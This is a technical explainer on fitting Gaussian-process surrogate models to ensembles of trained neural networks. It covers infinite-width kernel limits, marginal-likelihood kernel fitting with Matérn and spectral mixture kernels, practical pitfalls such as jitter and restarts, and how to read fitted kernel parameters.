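# Gaussian-process surrogates for finite trained neural networks

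## Gaussian processes, kernels and wide networks

A surrogate model is a simple model that reproduces the input-output behaviour of a more complicated one. Engineers use surrogates when the complicated model is too slow or too expensive to run many times. Suppose that simulating the airflow over one wing takes a day. An engineer can simulate fifty wing shapes, fit a fast function to the fifty drag values, and use it to search thousands of other shapes, running the simulation again only to check the promising ones. The function contains no fluid dynamics and only has to give roughly the right drag for a given shape.

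Cognitive scientists have worked in a comparable way since the 1950s. They cannot observe a memory or a shift of attention directly, so they record how people respond to what they see and hear, and build models that produce the same responses. In one tradition, Bayesian modelling of cognition, researchers express a learner's inclinations as a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible answers before the data arrive.

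Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, applied both practices to artificial neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a set of examples. Anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights, which nobody can do with a brain. But it is hard to predict from several million weights what the network will do with the next input, so Li and colleagues modelled its behaviour instead. They chose a Gaussian process as the simple model because its predictions come from a short formula and its properties depend on one function that a person can inspect. The choice also has a theoretical basis, since certain networks become Gaussian processes as their layers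 grow infinitely wide.

### Gaussian processes and their predictions

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function $m(x)$ and a kernel $k(x,x')$ determine the distribution. The kernel gives the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. Where it is large, the two values tend to rise and fall together, so observing one gives information about the other. People usually set the mean function to zero, in which case the kernel alone determines the distribution.

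A common kernel is

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d \frac{(x_d-x'_d)^2}{\ell_d^2}\Big).$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the function at any single input, and the lengthscale $\ell_d$ is the distance along input dimension $d$ over which function values stay correlated. Functions with a short lengthscale vary quickly along that dimension, while those with a very long one barely change, so a very long lengthscale implies that the dimension hardly matters.

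Now take $N$ training inputs with observed values $y = (y_1,\dots,y_N)$. The kernel values for every pair of training inputs form an $N \times N$ table, the Gram matrix $K$. The usual assumption is that each observation equals the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Given the data, the function's value at a new input $x_*$ again has a Gaussian distribution (the posterior), with mean and variance

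$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_*)] = m(x_*) + k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,(y - m(X)),$$

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

The vector $k_*$ lists the covariances between the new input and each training input, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The difference $y - m(X)$ is the part of the data not explained by the prior mean. The inverse matrix turns covariances into weights on the training values, with less weight on training points that repeat one another. The term $\sigma^2 I$ accounts for observation noise by lowering all the weights. The variance is its prior value $k(x_*,x_*)$ minus a reduction due to the training inputs. It depends on where those inputs lie but not on the observed values $y$, unless someone also used $y$ to choose the kernel.

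For example, suppose $s^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $m = 0$, with one training point $y_1 = 2$ about two thirds of a lengthscale from $x_*$, so that $k(x_*,x_1) = 0.8$. The posterior mean is $0.8 \times 2 / 1.25 = 1.28$ and the variance is $1 - 0.64/1.25 = 0.49$. A second observation of 2 at $x_1$ raises the mean only to 1.42, because it is mostly redundant. At an input many lengthscales away, the covariances are close to zero, so the prediction is close to the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1.

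The same mean turns up in a method that involves no probability. Kernel ridge regression looks for a function that keeps the squared error on the training data small while paying a penalty for complexity. Write each input as a vector of features $\phi(x)$ whose inner products give the kernel, $k(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$, and choose the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - w^\top \phi(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

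The resulting prediction at $x_*$ is $k_*^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$, which is the GP posterior mean with prior mean zero and noise variance $\sigma^2 = \lambda$. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) uses this formula with a kernel taken from a trained network, and so calls its output a predictive mean and the penalty a noise floor. The equivalence covers only the mean, since kernel ridge regression supplies no variance. If the squared error is averaged over the $N$ training points instead of summed, the matching noise variance is $N\lambda$.

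### Two limits of infinite width

The kernel still has to be chosen, and for neural networks, theory provides a way to derive one. A network's width is the number of units in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Two theorems describe networks as their width goes to infinity, one for networks with random weights and one for networks during training.

Begin with an untrained network that has one hidden layer of $M$ units,

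$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{M} W_j\, \phi(u_j^\top x + c_j),$$

where $\phi$ is now the nonlinear function that each unit applies. Draw all the weights independently with mean zero, and give the output weights $W_j$ a variance of $\sigma_w^2/M$, so that the sum stays of constant size as $M$ grows. The output is then a bias plus a sum of many small, independent and identically distributed terms, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian in the limit. The multidimensional version of the theorem covers the outputs at several inputs jointly, and joint Gaussianity at every finite set of inputs is just the definition of a GP. Radford Neal established this result in the mid-1990s, in work that most people now cite from his 1996 book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*.

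Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by induction, letting one layer after another become infinitely wide. Once a layer's outputs form a GP with kernel $K^{l-1}$, the next layer's kernel is

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big],$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the biases, and $z$ and $z'$ are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from $K^{l-1}$. So each step needs only three numbers from the layer below, and the final kernel depends on nothing but the depth, the nonlinearity and the two variances. In concurrent work, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, treated the case in which all the layers widen together.

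This GP describes the functions that random networks compute before training. Conditioning it on data with the posterior formulas is exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network, which is not what gradient descent does. The two methods can still give similar results. Lee and colleagues compared them on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), treating classification as regression on the class labels. The accuracy of their trained networks approached that of the GP as the networks got wider, and the best GP often outperformed conventional training.

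Training itself is the subject of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. With very small steps and squared error, the network's output at any input $x$ changes (up to a constant factor) according to

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i) - y_i\big),$$

where the neural tangent kernel $\Theta_t(x,x')$ is the inner product of the output's gradients, with respect to all the weights, at the two inputs. If two inputs have similar gradients, a step that corrects the error on one of them also shifts the output on the other. This equation holds at any width. The difficulty is that the gradients depend on the weights, so $\Theta_t$ depends on the random draw at the start and then moves throughout training.

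Jacot and colleagues proved that both complications vanish in the limit. The kernel at initialisation converges to a deterministic kernel $\Theta$, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the initialisation variance, and it stays at that value during training. The intuition is that in a very wide network each unit contributes so little that none has to move far. Each unit's own change shrinks to nothing while the sum of the changes is still enough to fit the data. With $\Theta$ fixed, the differential equation is linear and has an explicit solution. When training has run to convergence, and provided the kernel matrix has an inverse, the network computes

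$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

Here $\Theta(X,X)$ is the Gram matrix of $\Theta$ on the training inputs and $f_0$ is the network's function before training. This expression equals the GP posterior mean with $m = f_0$ and $\sigma^2 = 0$, so training an infinitely wide network in this regime is kernel regression with a fixed kernel. The errors shrink fastest along the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix with the largest eigenvalues, which Jacot and colleagues gave as a reason for stopping training early.

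The posterior variance does not carry over in the same way. Networks that start from different random weights end up different because their starting functions $f_0$ differ, and the covariance of $f_0$ is the kernel of the random-network GP, not $\Theta$. At each layer, the tangent kernel is the sum of the random-network kernel, which represents learning by the last layer, and a term that represents learning by all the layers beneath it. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the random-network limit gives a prior over functions, while the tangent-kernel limit describes how gradient descent changes a function.

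### Where finite networks depart from the limits

Real networks have finite width, which can make the derived kernels inaccurate in two ways. First, the tangent kernel at initialisation varies with the random draw of the weights, so a single derived kernel is at best an average over networks that differ.

The other is more serious, because it concerns what makes deep learning work. As a network trains, its hidden units come to respond to aspects of the input that matter for the task. This feature learning changes the gradients and hence the kernel. Huang and Deng (2026) state without qualification in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that an unchanging kernel cannot capture feature learning. They also show that the frozen kernel results from one particular way of taking the infinite-width limit. If one divides the output by the width instead of by its square root,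 and rescales the learning rate to match, the units of even an infinitely wide network change substantially and specialise.

Kaplan and colleagues trained a network to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, using only its chemical composition, and then ran kernel ridge regression with the network's tangent kernel. With the kernel from the trained weights, the mean absolute error was 2.24 kelvin, close to the network's own 2.11. With the kernel from the initial weights, it was 21.7, which is larger than the network's average prediction of 17.5. The ridge penalty or numerical conditioning may have contributed to this error along with missing features, but the tenfold difference strongly suggests that the kernel changed substantially during training.

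Other evidence suggests that the theoretical limit can be a good guide. Jacot and colleagues found that wide networks came close to it in numerical tests using points on a circle and MNIST. Lee and colleagues found that their trained fully connected networks performed better as they became wider and more like a GP. The limit is evidently a better guide for some networks than for others.

In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) tried to determine when neural tangent kernel theory describes finite networks. Earlier experiments had mostly used shallow networks, and they suspected that depth and initialisation mattered as much as width. They classified networks using $\chi$, a quantity from the theory of random networks. It is the factor by which the squared size of a gradient changes as it passes back through one layer. Gradients vanish with depth if $\chi < 1$ (the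 ordered phase) and explode if $\chi > 1$ (the chaotic phase). Several researchers had recommended initialising networks near the border between the phases, $\chi = 1$, which is called the edge of chaos. For the ReLU nonlinearity, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$, so the border lies at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$.

They first measured how much the kernel varies across random initializations. For fully connected networks with ReLU or tanh units and widths from 50 to 500, they drew 200 sets of initial weights per setting and computed the ratio $\mathbb{E}[\Theta_0(x,x)^2]/\mathbb{E}[\Theta_0(x,x)]^2$, which equals one when the kernel is deterministic. In the ordered phase, the ratio stayed near one at any depth. In the chaotic phase, it grew exponentially with depth divided by width, so a width that makes the kernel nearly deterministic at three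 layers may not do so at thirty. At the edge of chaos, the kernel's standard deviation remained below its mean but was not always negligible.

They then trained networks of width 256 by gradient descent on 128 MNIST images and recorded the relative change in the kernel matrix. As before, the kernel barely changed in the ordered phase, changed a great deal in deep chaotic networks, and changed by an intermediate amount at the edge of chaos. Shallow networks stayed close to the theory even in the chaotic phase. In the ordered phase the theory held at every depth, but by about 20 layers most networks could no longer reach a low training loss. Their kernel matrices become nearly singular as depth grows, which makes some errors almost impossible to correct. Deep networks whose kernels stay fixed therefore mostly fail to train.

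The study tested only fully connected networks and used only 128 images in its training experiment, so its numerical boundaries are no guide to modern networks. The dependence on the ratio of depth to width is better supported, because Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica had already proved it in 2019 for ReLU networks at the edge of chaos. Seleznova and Kutyniok concluded that deep networks outside the ordered phase needed a new theoretical approach. Dynamical mean-field theory, which Huang and Deng review, provides part of one. Its equations also describe networks in a limit, but they include how the kernels evolve during training.

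### Two kernels from a finite network

The alternative is to take the kernel from finite networks directly, and there are two ways to do it.

Li and colleagues fit the kernel to the predictions of many trained networks. The networks share an architecture and a training procedure and differ only in what is random, such as the initial weights. Li and colleagues choose a kernel with a few adjustable parameters and set them to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the networks' predictions under the GP. Because one kernel is fitted to all the networks together, it describes the tendencies of the family, such as how smooth its functions are or which frequencies dominate in them. It plays the role of the Bayesian cognitive scientist's prior, but for a population of networks instead of people. It is the right tool for studying how networks of a certain design tend to behave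 on a certain kind of data.

One can also compute a kernel directly from the network. The gradient kernel, also called the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of one network's gradients at two inputs. It can be evaluated at any weights, including those at the end of training, when it reflects the features the network has learned. It requires no parametric form and no search over kernel parameters. Kaplan and colleagues use this approach. Their kernel is specific to one network and suits questions about that network's function, such as which materials the network treats as similar.

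Neither kernel substitutes well for the other. A fitted kernel averages over random seeds, so it cannot explain why a particular network made a particular mistake. A gradient kernel can help explain that mistake, but it does not show whether another network, trained the same way from different initial weights, would have made it too.

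## Fitting a kernel to the predictions of trained networks

Li and colleagues fit a kernel to network predictions with the same calculation that statisticians use to fit a GP to measurements. With networks, however, a researcher can get more functions by training more of them.

### Collecting the predictions

The researcher first decides which networks the surrogate should describe by choosing a network family and a dataset family. A network family might consist of fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, all trained with the same optimiser and learning rate. A dataset family is a set of datasets with some common structure, such as sums of sine waves with the same frequencies but different phases. For a single regression problem, the family can contain just one dataset. With no dataset, the surrogate describes untrained networks.

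The researcher then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a network from the network family and a dataset from the dataset family, each uniformly at random.
2. Split the dataset into a training part and an evaluation part.
3. Train the network on the training part.
4. Record the trained network's predictions at the evaluation inputs.

After $T$ rounds there are $T$ pairs $(X_t, g_t)$, where $X_t$ holds the evaluation inputs and $g_t$ the network's predictions there.

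The values in $g_t$ are the network's predictions at the evaluation inputs, and the fit does not use the true labels there. Suppose the labels follow a rapidly oscillating curve and the networks learn only its slow trend. A kernel fitted to the labels would have a short lengthscale, while a kernel fitted to the predictions would have a long one. The long lengthscale is correct for a surrogate, because the networks compute smooth functions. It is also better to use evaluation inputs from outside the training set, because a network that has fitted its training data closely mostly reproduces the labels at the training inputs, and its own tendencies show up in its predictions elsewhere.

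The last step is to choose the kernel parameters $\theta$ that maximise the product of the marginal likelihoods over all pairs:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(g_t \mid X_t).$$

Each factor is the probability density that a GP with parameters $\theta$ assigns to one network's predictions. The likelihood is called "marginal" because it averages over every function the GP could produce. This leaves only the few numbers in $\theta$ to optimise, and statisticians call this optimisation type-II maximum likelihood.

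### The marginal likelihood

For one network with predictions $g$ at $n$ inputs, the log marginal likelihood under a zero-mean GP is

$$\log p_\theta(g \mid X) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top (K_\theta + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} g \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert K_\theta + \sigma^2 I\rvert \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi ,$$

where $K_\theta$ is the Gram matrix of the inputs. The first term measures fit. It is close to zero when the predictions vary together in the way the kernel implies, and strongly negative when, for example, two inputs with high covariance have very different values. The second term measures complexity. The determinant grows with the volume of prediction patterns over which the kernel spreads its probability. A kernel that allows many different patterns has a large determinant and must give each pattern a lower density. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, describes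 the result as an automatic Occam's razor, since a more flexible kernel scores higher only if the better fit pays for the lost density.

Two kernels can be compared by hand on noise-free observations at three inputs, 0, 1 and 2. The first kernel, $k = \max(0,\, 1 - \text{distance}/2)$, gives neighbouring inputs a covariance of 0.5 and the two end points a covariance of 0. The second treats the three values as independent with variance 1. The determinant of the Gram matrix is 0.5 for the first kernel and 1 for the second. Both log likelihoods contain the same constant, $-\tfrac{3}{2}\log 2\pi = -2.76$.

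| Predictions | Kernel | Fit term | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | smooth | −1.00 | +0.35 | −3.41 |
| (1, 1, 1) | independent | −1.50 | 0 | −4.26 |
| (0, 1, 0) | smooth | −1.00 | +0.35 | −3.41 |
| (0, 1, 0) | independent | −0.50 | 0 | −3.26 |

Predictions of (1, 1, 1) therefore lead to the smooth kernel, and predictions of (0, 1, 0) lead to the rough one. For the flat predictions, the smooth kernel is better on both terms. For the spiky predictions, the smooth kernel is simpler but fits worse, and the loss of fit is slightly larger than the gain from simplicity. Textbooks usually describe this second pattern. According to the lecture slides of LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, the fit term tends to fall as the lengthscale grows while the complexity term rises, and the best lengthscale balances the two.

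With several networks, the logarithms add. A flat network contributes 0.85 in favour of the smooth kernel and a spiky one contributes 0.15 against it, so a fit to five spiky networks and one flat one would still select the smooth kernel. The fitted kernel is therefore a compromise across the family, and may differ from the one that would be selected for most of the networks individually.

Real fits choose among a continuum of kernels. The marginal likelihood has a derivative with respect to each parameter, which Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, writes as

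$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\log p_\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top K^{-1}\frac{\partial K}{\partial\theta_j}K^{-1} g - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(K^{-1}\frac{\partial K}{\partial\theta_j}\Big),$$

with the noise now included in $K$. An optimiser can follow this gradient uphill, which replaces a search over a grid of parameter values. Li and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser common in neural-network training, usually for a few hundred steps.

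### The Matérn and spectral mixture kernels

The search can only find kernels of the form the researcher wrote down. Li and colleagues used two forms. For data with several input features they used the Matérn-5/2 kernel with a separate lengthscale for each feature, following Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*. Its standard form is

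$$k(x,x') = \theta_0\Big(1 + \sqrt5\, r + \tfrac{5}{3} r^2\Big)\exp\big(-\sqrt5\, r\big), \qquad r^2 = \sum_d \frac{(x_d - x'_d)^2}{\theta_d^2}.$$

The amplitude $\theta_0$ and the lengthscales $\theta_d$ play the same roles as $s^2$ and $\ell_d$ in the previous section's kernel. The version with separate lengthscales is called automatic relevance determination because a very long lengthscale marks a feature as irrelevant.

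The 5/2 is the value of a smoothness parameter $\nu$ that the researcher fixes in advance. Rasmussen and Williams explain in the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), that functions from a Matérn GP have $k$ derivatives exactly when $\nu > k$, so $\nu = 5/2$ gives two. The squared exponential kernel of the previous section is the limit of infinite $\nu$ and gives functions with derivatives of every order. Snoek and colleagues considered that unrealistically smooth for the functions they were optimising. The exact choice above 5/2 makes little difference, since Rasmussen and Williams doubt that noisy data of ordinary size could distinguish $\nu = 7/2$ from infinity.

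The other form is the spectral mixture kernel. It rests on Bochner's theorem, by which a stationary kernel, meaning one that depends only on the separation $\tau = x - x'$, is a sum or integral of waves with non-negative weights. The function that gives the weight of each frequency is the spectral density. Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, modelled this density as a mixture of $Q$ Gaussian bumps and transformed it back into a kernel:

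$$k(\tau) = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} w_q \prod_{p=1}^{P} \exp\big(-2\pi^2\tau_p^2\, v_q^{(p)}\big)\cos\big(2\pi\tau_p\,\mu_q^{(p)}\big).$$

Here $P$ is the number of input dimensions. The weight $w_q$ is the variance contributed by component $q$, and the weights add up to the function's total variance. The mean $\mu_q$ is a frequency, so the component's period is $1/\mu_q$. The variance $v_q$ controls how quickly the correlation decays with distance, with a lengthscale of $1/(2\pi\sqrt{v_q})$. For a single component in one dimension with $\mu = 5$ and $v = 0.25$, function values half a period apart (0.1) have a correlation of −0.95, values one period apart (0.2) have a correlation of 0.82, and values five periods apart have a correlation below 0.01. With $v$ near zero, the pattern would repeat almost exactly over many periods. With $\mu = 0$, the component is a squared exponential kernel.

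The formulas printed in the 2023 version of Li and colleagues' paper differ from these standard forms, apparently by mistake. The Matérn exponent appears as $-5\sqrt5\,r$ instead of $-\sqrt5\,r$, which gives a correlation of about 0.00007 at a distance of one lengthscale, where the correct value is 0.52. Rasmussen and Williams point out that the smoothness of the functions a kernel describes depends on its shape near zero distance. The printed kernel has a sharp peak there, where the correct Matérn-5/2 kernel is flat, so it describes functions without even a first derivative. In the spectral mixture kernel, the cosine contains $2\pi^2$ instead of $2\pi$, so a component with a stated frequency of 5 would oscillate at 15.7. The printed version also uses one cosine of the inner product $\tau^\top\mu$ instead of a product of cosines. This gives a different but valid kernel, which is identical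 to the standard one when there is only one input dimension.

These slips may be only typographical. GPyTorch, the library whose initialisation Li and colleagues followed, has $2\pi$ in its code. For inputs with several dimensions, it differs from Wilson and Adams by summing the components within each dimension and then multiplying those sums together. *GPatt* (2013), which applies spectral mixtures to higher-dimensional inputs, also uses a product over dimensions. A product of sums contains every combination of frequencies across dimensions, so parameters from one version do not carry over to the other.

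The spectral mixture kernel is the better choice for one-dimensional inputs when the question is about frequencies. With enough components, it can approximate any stationary kernel, including those with negative covariances, which a Matérn kernel never has. Wilson and Adams fitted several kernels to 200 months of atmospheric carbon dioxide readings and predicted the next 301 months. The mean squared error was 9.5 with the spectral mixture kernel and 1,200 with a Matérn kernel, because only the spectral mixture kernel captured the seasonal cycle and the trend.

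Spectral mixture kernels have too many parameters in higher dimensions. With ten components, the kernel has 30 parameters for one input feature and 210 for ten, while a Matérn kernel with a separate lengthscale for each of ten features has 11. Li and colleagues switched to the Matérn kernel for their real regression datasets because the spectral mixture can perform poorly with many features. Even the Matérn kernel's separate lengthscales are a risk with little data. *Adaptive Simulation-based Training of AI Decision-makers using Bayesian Optimization* (2017) warns that they make overfitting easier than a single shared lengthscale. Li and colleagues fitted their Matérn kernel to predictions on a validation set of 8 per cent of the data, or about 160 inputs for the larger datasets if they first cut those to 2,000 points.

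### Choices in running the fit

No theorem establishes how many networks are enough. Li and colleagues used between 10 and 50 per ensemble, with 20 networks and 20 target functions in one experiment. A simple check is to fit the kernel separately to two halves of the ensemble and compare the results. In their study of untrained networks, Li and colleagues fitted a kernel to each of several ensembles and averaged the kernels, which also gave them a standard error.

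Many functions are more useful for fitting a kernel than many points on one function. Wilson and Adams drew 100 points from a GP with a known Matérn kernel and fitted a ten-component spectral mixture to them. The fitted kernel reached a log marginal likelihood of −133, higher than the −138 of the kernel that had generated the data. The optimiser had fitted chance features of that one draw, even though the complexity term had eliminated six of the ten components. Such features tend to average out over an ensemble if its members differ enough.

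#### Restarts and starting frequencies

The marginal likelihood can have many local maxima, especially as a function of the frequencies in a spectral mixture. If the predictions cover an interval of length $L$, a wave whose frequency is wrong by much more than $1/L$ goes out of phase with the data. The likelihood then has a narrow peak around each good frequency, and between peaks its gradient is little help in finding one. Wilson and Adams started from random values, arguing that the exponential factor in each component smooths the objective. A large $v_q$ does make a component cover a band of frequencies, which the optimiser can narrow later. Li and colleagues still found several maxima, so they optimised from three random starting points and kept the best result. Three is few for ten components, and fits with similar likelihoods but different frequencies would be a reason to distrust the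 kernel. In one experiment they averaged over ten initialisations, which is a better guide to stability.

The range of starting frequencies depends on the spacing of the inputs. With evenly spaced inputs, every frequency above half the sampling rate (the Nyquist frequency) is indistinguishable from some lower one. In the carbon dioxide data, Wilson and Adams found a peak at 1.08 cycles per month, which at monthly readings is indistinguishable from 0.08, the yearly cycle. This did not harm the predictions, but someone reading the period off the kernel would have got it wrong. Restricting frequencies to those below the Nyquist limit avoids the problem. For 200 even points on the interval from 0 to 1, the limit is about 100 cycles per unit, and Li and colleagues used lower starting frequencies because their target functions contained no frequencies above 50.

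By default, GPyTorch draws starting frequencies between zero and half the reciprocal of the smallest gap between inputs. On an even grid, that upper limit is the Nyquist frequency. With the same 200 points scattered at random, the closest pair will typically be about 0.000025 apart, so the starting frequencies will range up to about 20,000. The library also has a routine that starts from the empirical spectrum of the data. The documentation recommends this routine for evenly spaced inputs, which a researcher can always choose if the network can be queried at any input. The routine measures frequency in cycles per sample, so the inputs should be one unit apart.

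#### Jitter

A trained network always returns the same output for the same input, so its predictions contain no observation noise. The term $\sigma^2 I$ stays in the formula because nearby inputs produce almost identical rows in the Gram matrix, which makes the inverse unstable, and adding a small constant to the diagonal fixes this. However, the formula treats this jitter as real noise, so a large value can change which kernel fits best. Adding 0.5 to the diagonal of both kernels in the three-point example reverses the choice for the spiky predictions (0, 1, 0), which now score −3.67 under the smooth kernel and −3.70 under the independent one. With that much assumed noise, the spike can plausibly be a smooth function plus an error at the middle point.

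Li and colleagues tried jitter values from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ in some experiments that ranked by marginal likelihood, and the ranking did not change. In another experiment they used 0.5 and reported that the result was sensitive to this value. For fitting a kernel, it seems sensible to use the smallest jitter that keeps the computation stable, then repeat the fit with a jitter ten times larger.

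#### Computing time

Inverting an $n \times n$ Gram matrix takes a number of operations proportional to $n^3$, and the optimiser needs a new inverse at every step. If all the networks make predictions at the same inputs, they can share it. The objective then becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(g_t \mid X) = -\tfrac{T}{2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(K^{-1}S) + \log|K| + n\log 2\pi\Big], \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t g_t^\top,$$

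again with the noise included in $K$. Everything the fit uses about the networks is in $S$, the table of average products of predictions at each pair of inputs. Adding more networks to the ensemble hardly slows down the fit.

Fitting the kernel takes more computation as the number of inputs, $n$, grows. A few hundred inputs are easy to handle, but ten thousand require on the order of $10^{12}$ operations per step. Li and colleagues suggest using inducing points, though they did not use them. This method summarises the function by its values at $m$ representative inputs, which reduces the number of operations to about $nm^2$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 200$, that is 2,500 times fewer. The representative inputs must be dense enough to follow the function, so networks that oscillate quickly need many of them, which reduces the saving.

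For larger networks, training requires the most computation. Li and colleagues' largest comparison covered 32 combinations of activation function, depth, width and learning rate, with 50 networks for each, or 1,600 trained networks per dataset. This was feasible because the networks had at most four hidden layers of 64 units. Li and colleagues mention that faster training methods might help, but training 50 copies of a large language model just to fit a kernel would be impractical.

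### What the fit assumes

The objective treats every network's predictions as an independent draw from one zero-mean, stationary GP. For trained networks, none of this is quite true.

With a zero mean, a constant offset in the predictions can change which kernel scores higher. If the spiky predictions (0, 1, 0) are shifted up by one unit to (1, 2, 1), their shape stays the same, but the smooth kernel now scores higher, with a log marginal likelihood of −4.41 against −5.76 for the independent kernel. With no mean function to absorb the offset, the kernel has to account for it, and values that are all positive look like strong correlation. Untrained networks don't have this problem if their output weights and biases have mean zero, because their average output over initialisations is then zero at every input. For trained networks, it helps to standardise the targets, as Li and colleagues did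 with their real datasets, or to fit a constant mean along with the kernel, as Snoek and colleagues did, but neither removes a trend that all the networks have learned.

Stationarity does not hold even where the infinite-width theory is exact. The output variance of an infinitely wide ReLU network grows with the input's distance from the origin, so the covariance depends on the positions of two inputs as well as the distance between them. One of Li and colleagues' target functions oscillates quickly on the left of its input range and slowly on the right. A stationary kernel can only describe a mixture of the two behaviours, so it will be wrong on both sides.

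Wilson and Adams had good reason to assume stationarity, because a single function reveals almost nothing about its covariance without some assumption. That reason is weaker for a network family, which provides many functions to learn from and so makes it possible to test the assumption. If the kernel is stationary, entries of $S$ for equally separated points on an even grid should be about equal. If they drift from one end of the grid to the other, a stationary kernel is the wrong form. The Gaussian assumption and the smoothness of the kernel can also fail. Li and colleagues noticed that their spectral mixture surrogate of untrained ReLU networks could not reproduce the sharp cusp in the networks' functions, because that kernel produces only smooth functions.

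Type-II maximum likelihood also gives a single value for each parameter and ignores others that would fit almost as well. Snoek and colleagues argued for averaging over the plausible values instead. They used GPs to search for good settings of learning algorithms, and on a standard test function the search went better with averaging than with point estimates. Each search started with only a handful of observations, when the parameters are most uncertain. An ensemble of fifty networks should determine the parameters more tightly, but not as tightly as the assumption that the networks are independent implies.

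Networks that train on the same data learn much the same function. The predictions of network $t$ can be written as $g_t = h + e_t$, where $h$ is the average over the ensemble and $e_t$ is that network's deviation from it. Then $S$ equals $hh^\top$ plus the covariance of the deviations. If the deviations are small, $S$ is close to what a single network would have given, and the fifty networks amount to about one draw. The best-fitting parameters barely change, since identical copies only multiply the objective by a constant, but any estimate of their uncertainty will be wrong. For example, a standard error computed from the curvature of the likelihood would be too small by a factor of about seven, the square root of fifty. Training on several datasets from a family, as in the experiment with twenty target functions, supplies distinct draws. Subtracting $h$ before fitting gives a kernel for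 the disagreement between networks rather than for the functions they learn.

A kernel fitted to untrained networks approximates a prior over functions, because those networks have seen no data. For trained networks, Li and colleagues speak of an implicit posterior. The comparison is loose, because a GP posterior's mean follows the training data and its variance shrinks near the training inputs. A GP with zero mean and a stationary kernel has neither property. It retains general properties of the trained functions, such as how quickly they vary, but not where they are high or low.

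Conditioning the GP on training data with the formulas of the previous section can recover that information, and Li and colleagues did this to look for influential training points. The fitted kernel then serves as a prior, and the training data are used twice, first to train the networks whose predictions the kernel was fitted to and again in the conditioning. Ordinary GP regression also uses the data twice when the kernel is fitted to the same data. This usually does little harm when the kernel has few parameters, but the resulting variances can be too small.

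## Reading a fitted kernel

The parameters of a fitted kernel are useful only if someone can translate them into statements about the networks, such as "these functions cross zero about ten times over the input range" or "the third feature hardly matters". The translation is mostly simple arithmetic. However, the same parameter value can mean different things in different kernels, and a kernel of the wrong form can give a misleading answer with no sign that it is wrong.

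### From parameters to statements

Dividing $k(\tau)$ by $k(0)$ gives the correlation between function values a distance $\tau$ apart. The lengthscale summarises how quickly this correlation decays, but its meaning depends on the form of the kernel. At a distance of one lengthscale, the correlation is 0.61 for the squared exponential kernel, 0.52 for the Matérn-5/2 and 0.37 for the Matérn-1/2. When two kernels have different forms, comparing the distances at which their correlations fall to one half is safer than comparing their lengthscales.

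For a zero-mean GP whose functions have a derivative, a formula that Stephen Rice derived in the 1940s turns the kernel into a count. On average the functions cross zero

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{-k''(0)}{k(0)}}$$

times per unit of input. This works out as $0.41/\ell$ for a Matérn-5/2 kernel and $2\sqrt{\mu^2+v}$ for a single spectral mixture component. With $\mu = 5$ and $v = 0.25$, the networks should cross zero about ten times between 0 and 1, and anyone can plot them and count.

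A peak in the kernel away from zero distance indicates periodicity. Its position is the period, and its height shows how closely the functions repeat themselves. When there are several periods, the spectral density is easier to read because it separates frequencies that overlap in the kernel. A narrow bump in the density means a sustained oscillation, and a broad bump centred on zero means irregular variation. Weight is only one measure of a component's importance. Suppose one component has weight 3 and frequency 2, and another has weight 1 and frequency 20, both with narrow bumps. The slow component accounts for three quarters of the variance, but the fast one accounts for 97 per cent of the mean squared slope.

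The numbering of the components is arbitrary. Two runs of the optimiser can find the same kernel with the components in a different order, or with one bump split between two components. Averaging kernels or densities over runs therefore makes sense, but averaging the parameters of "component 3" does not.

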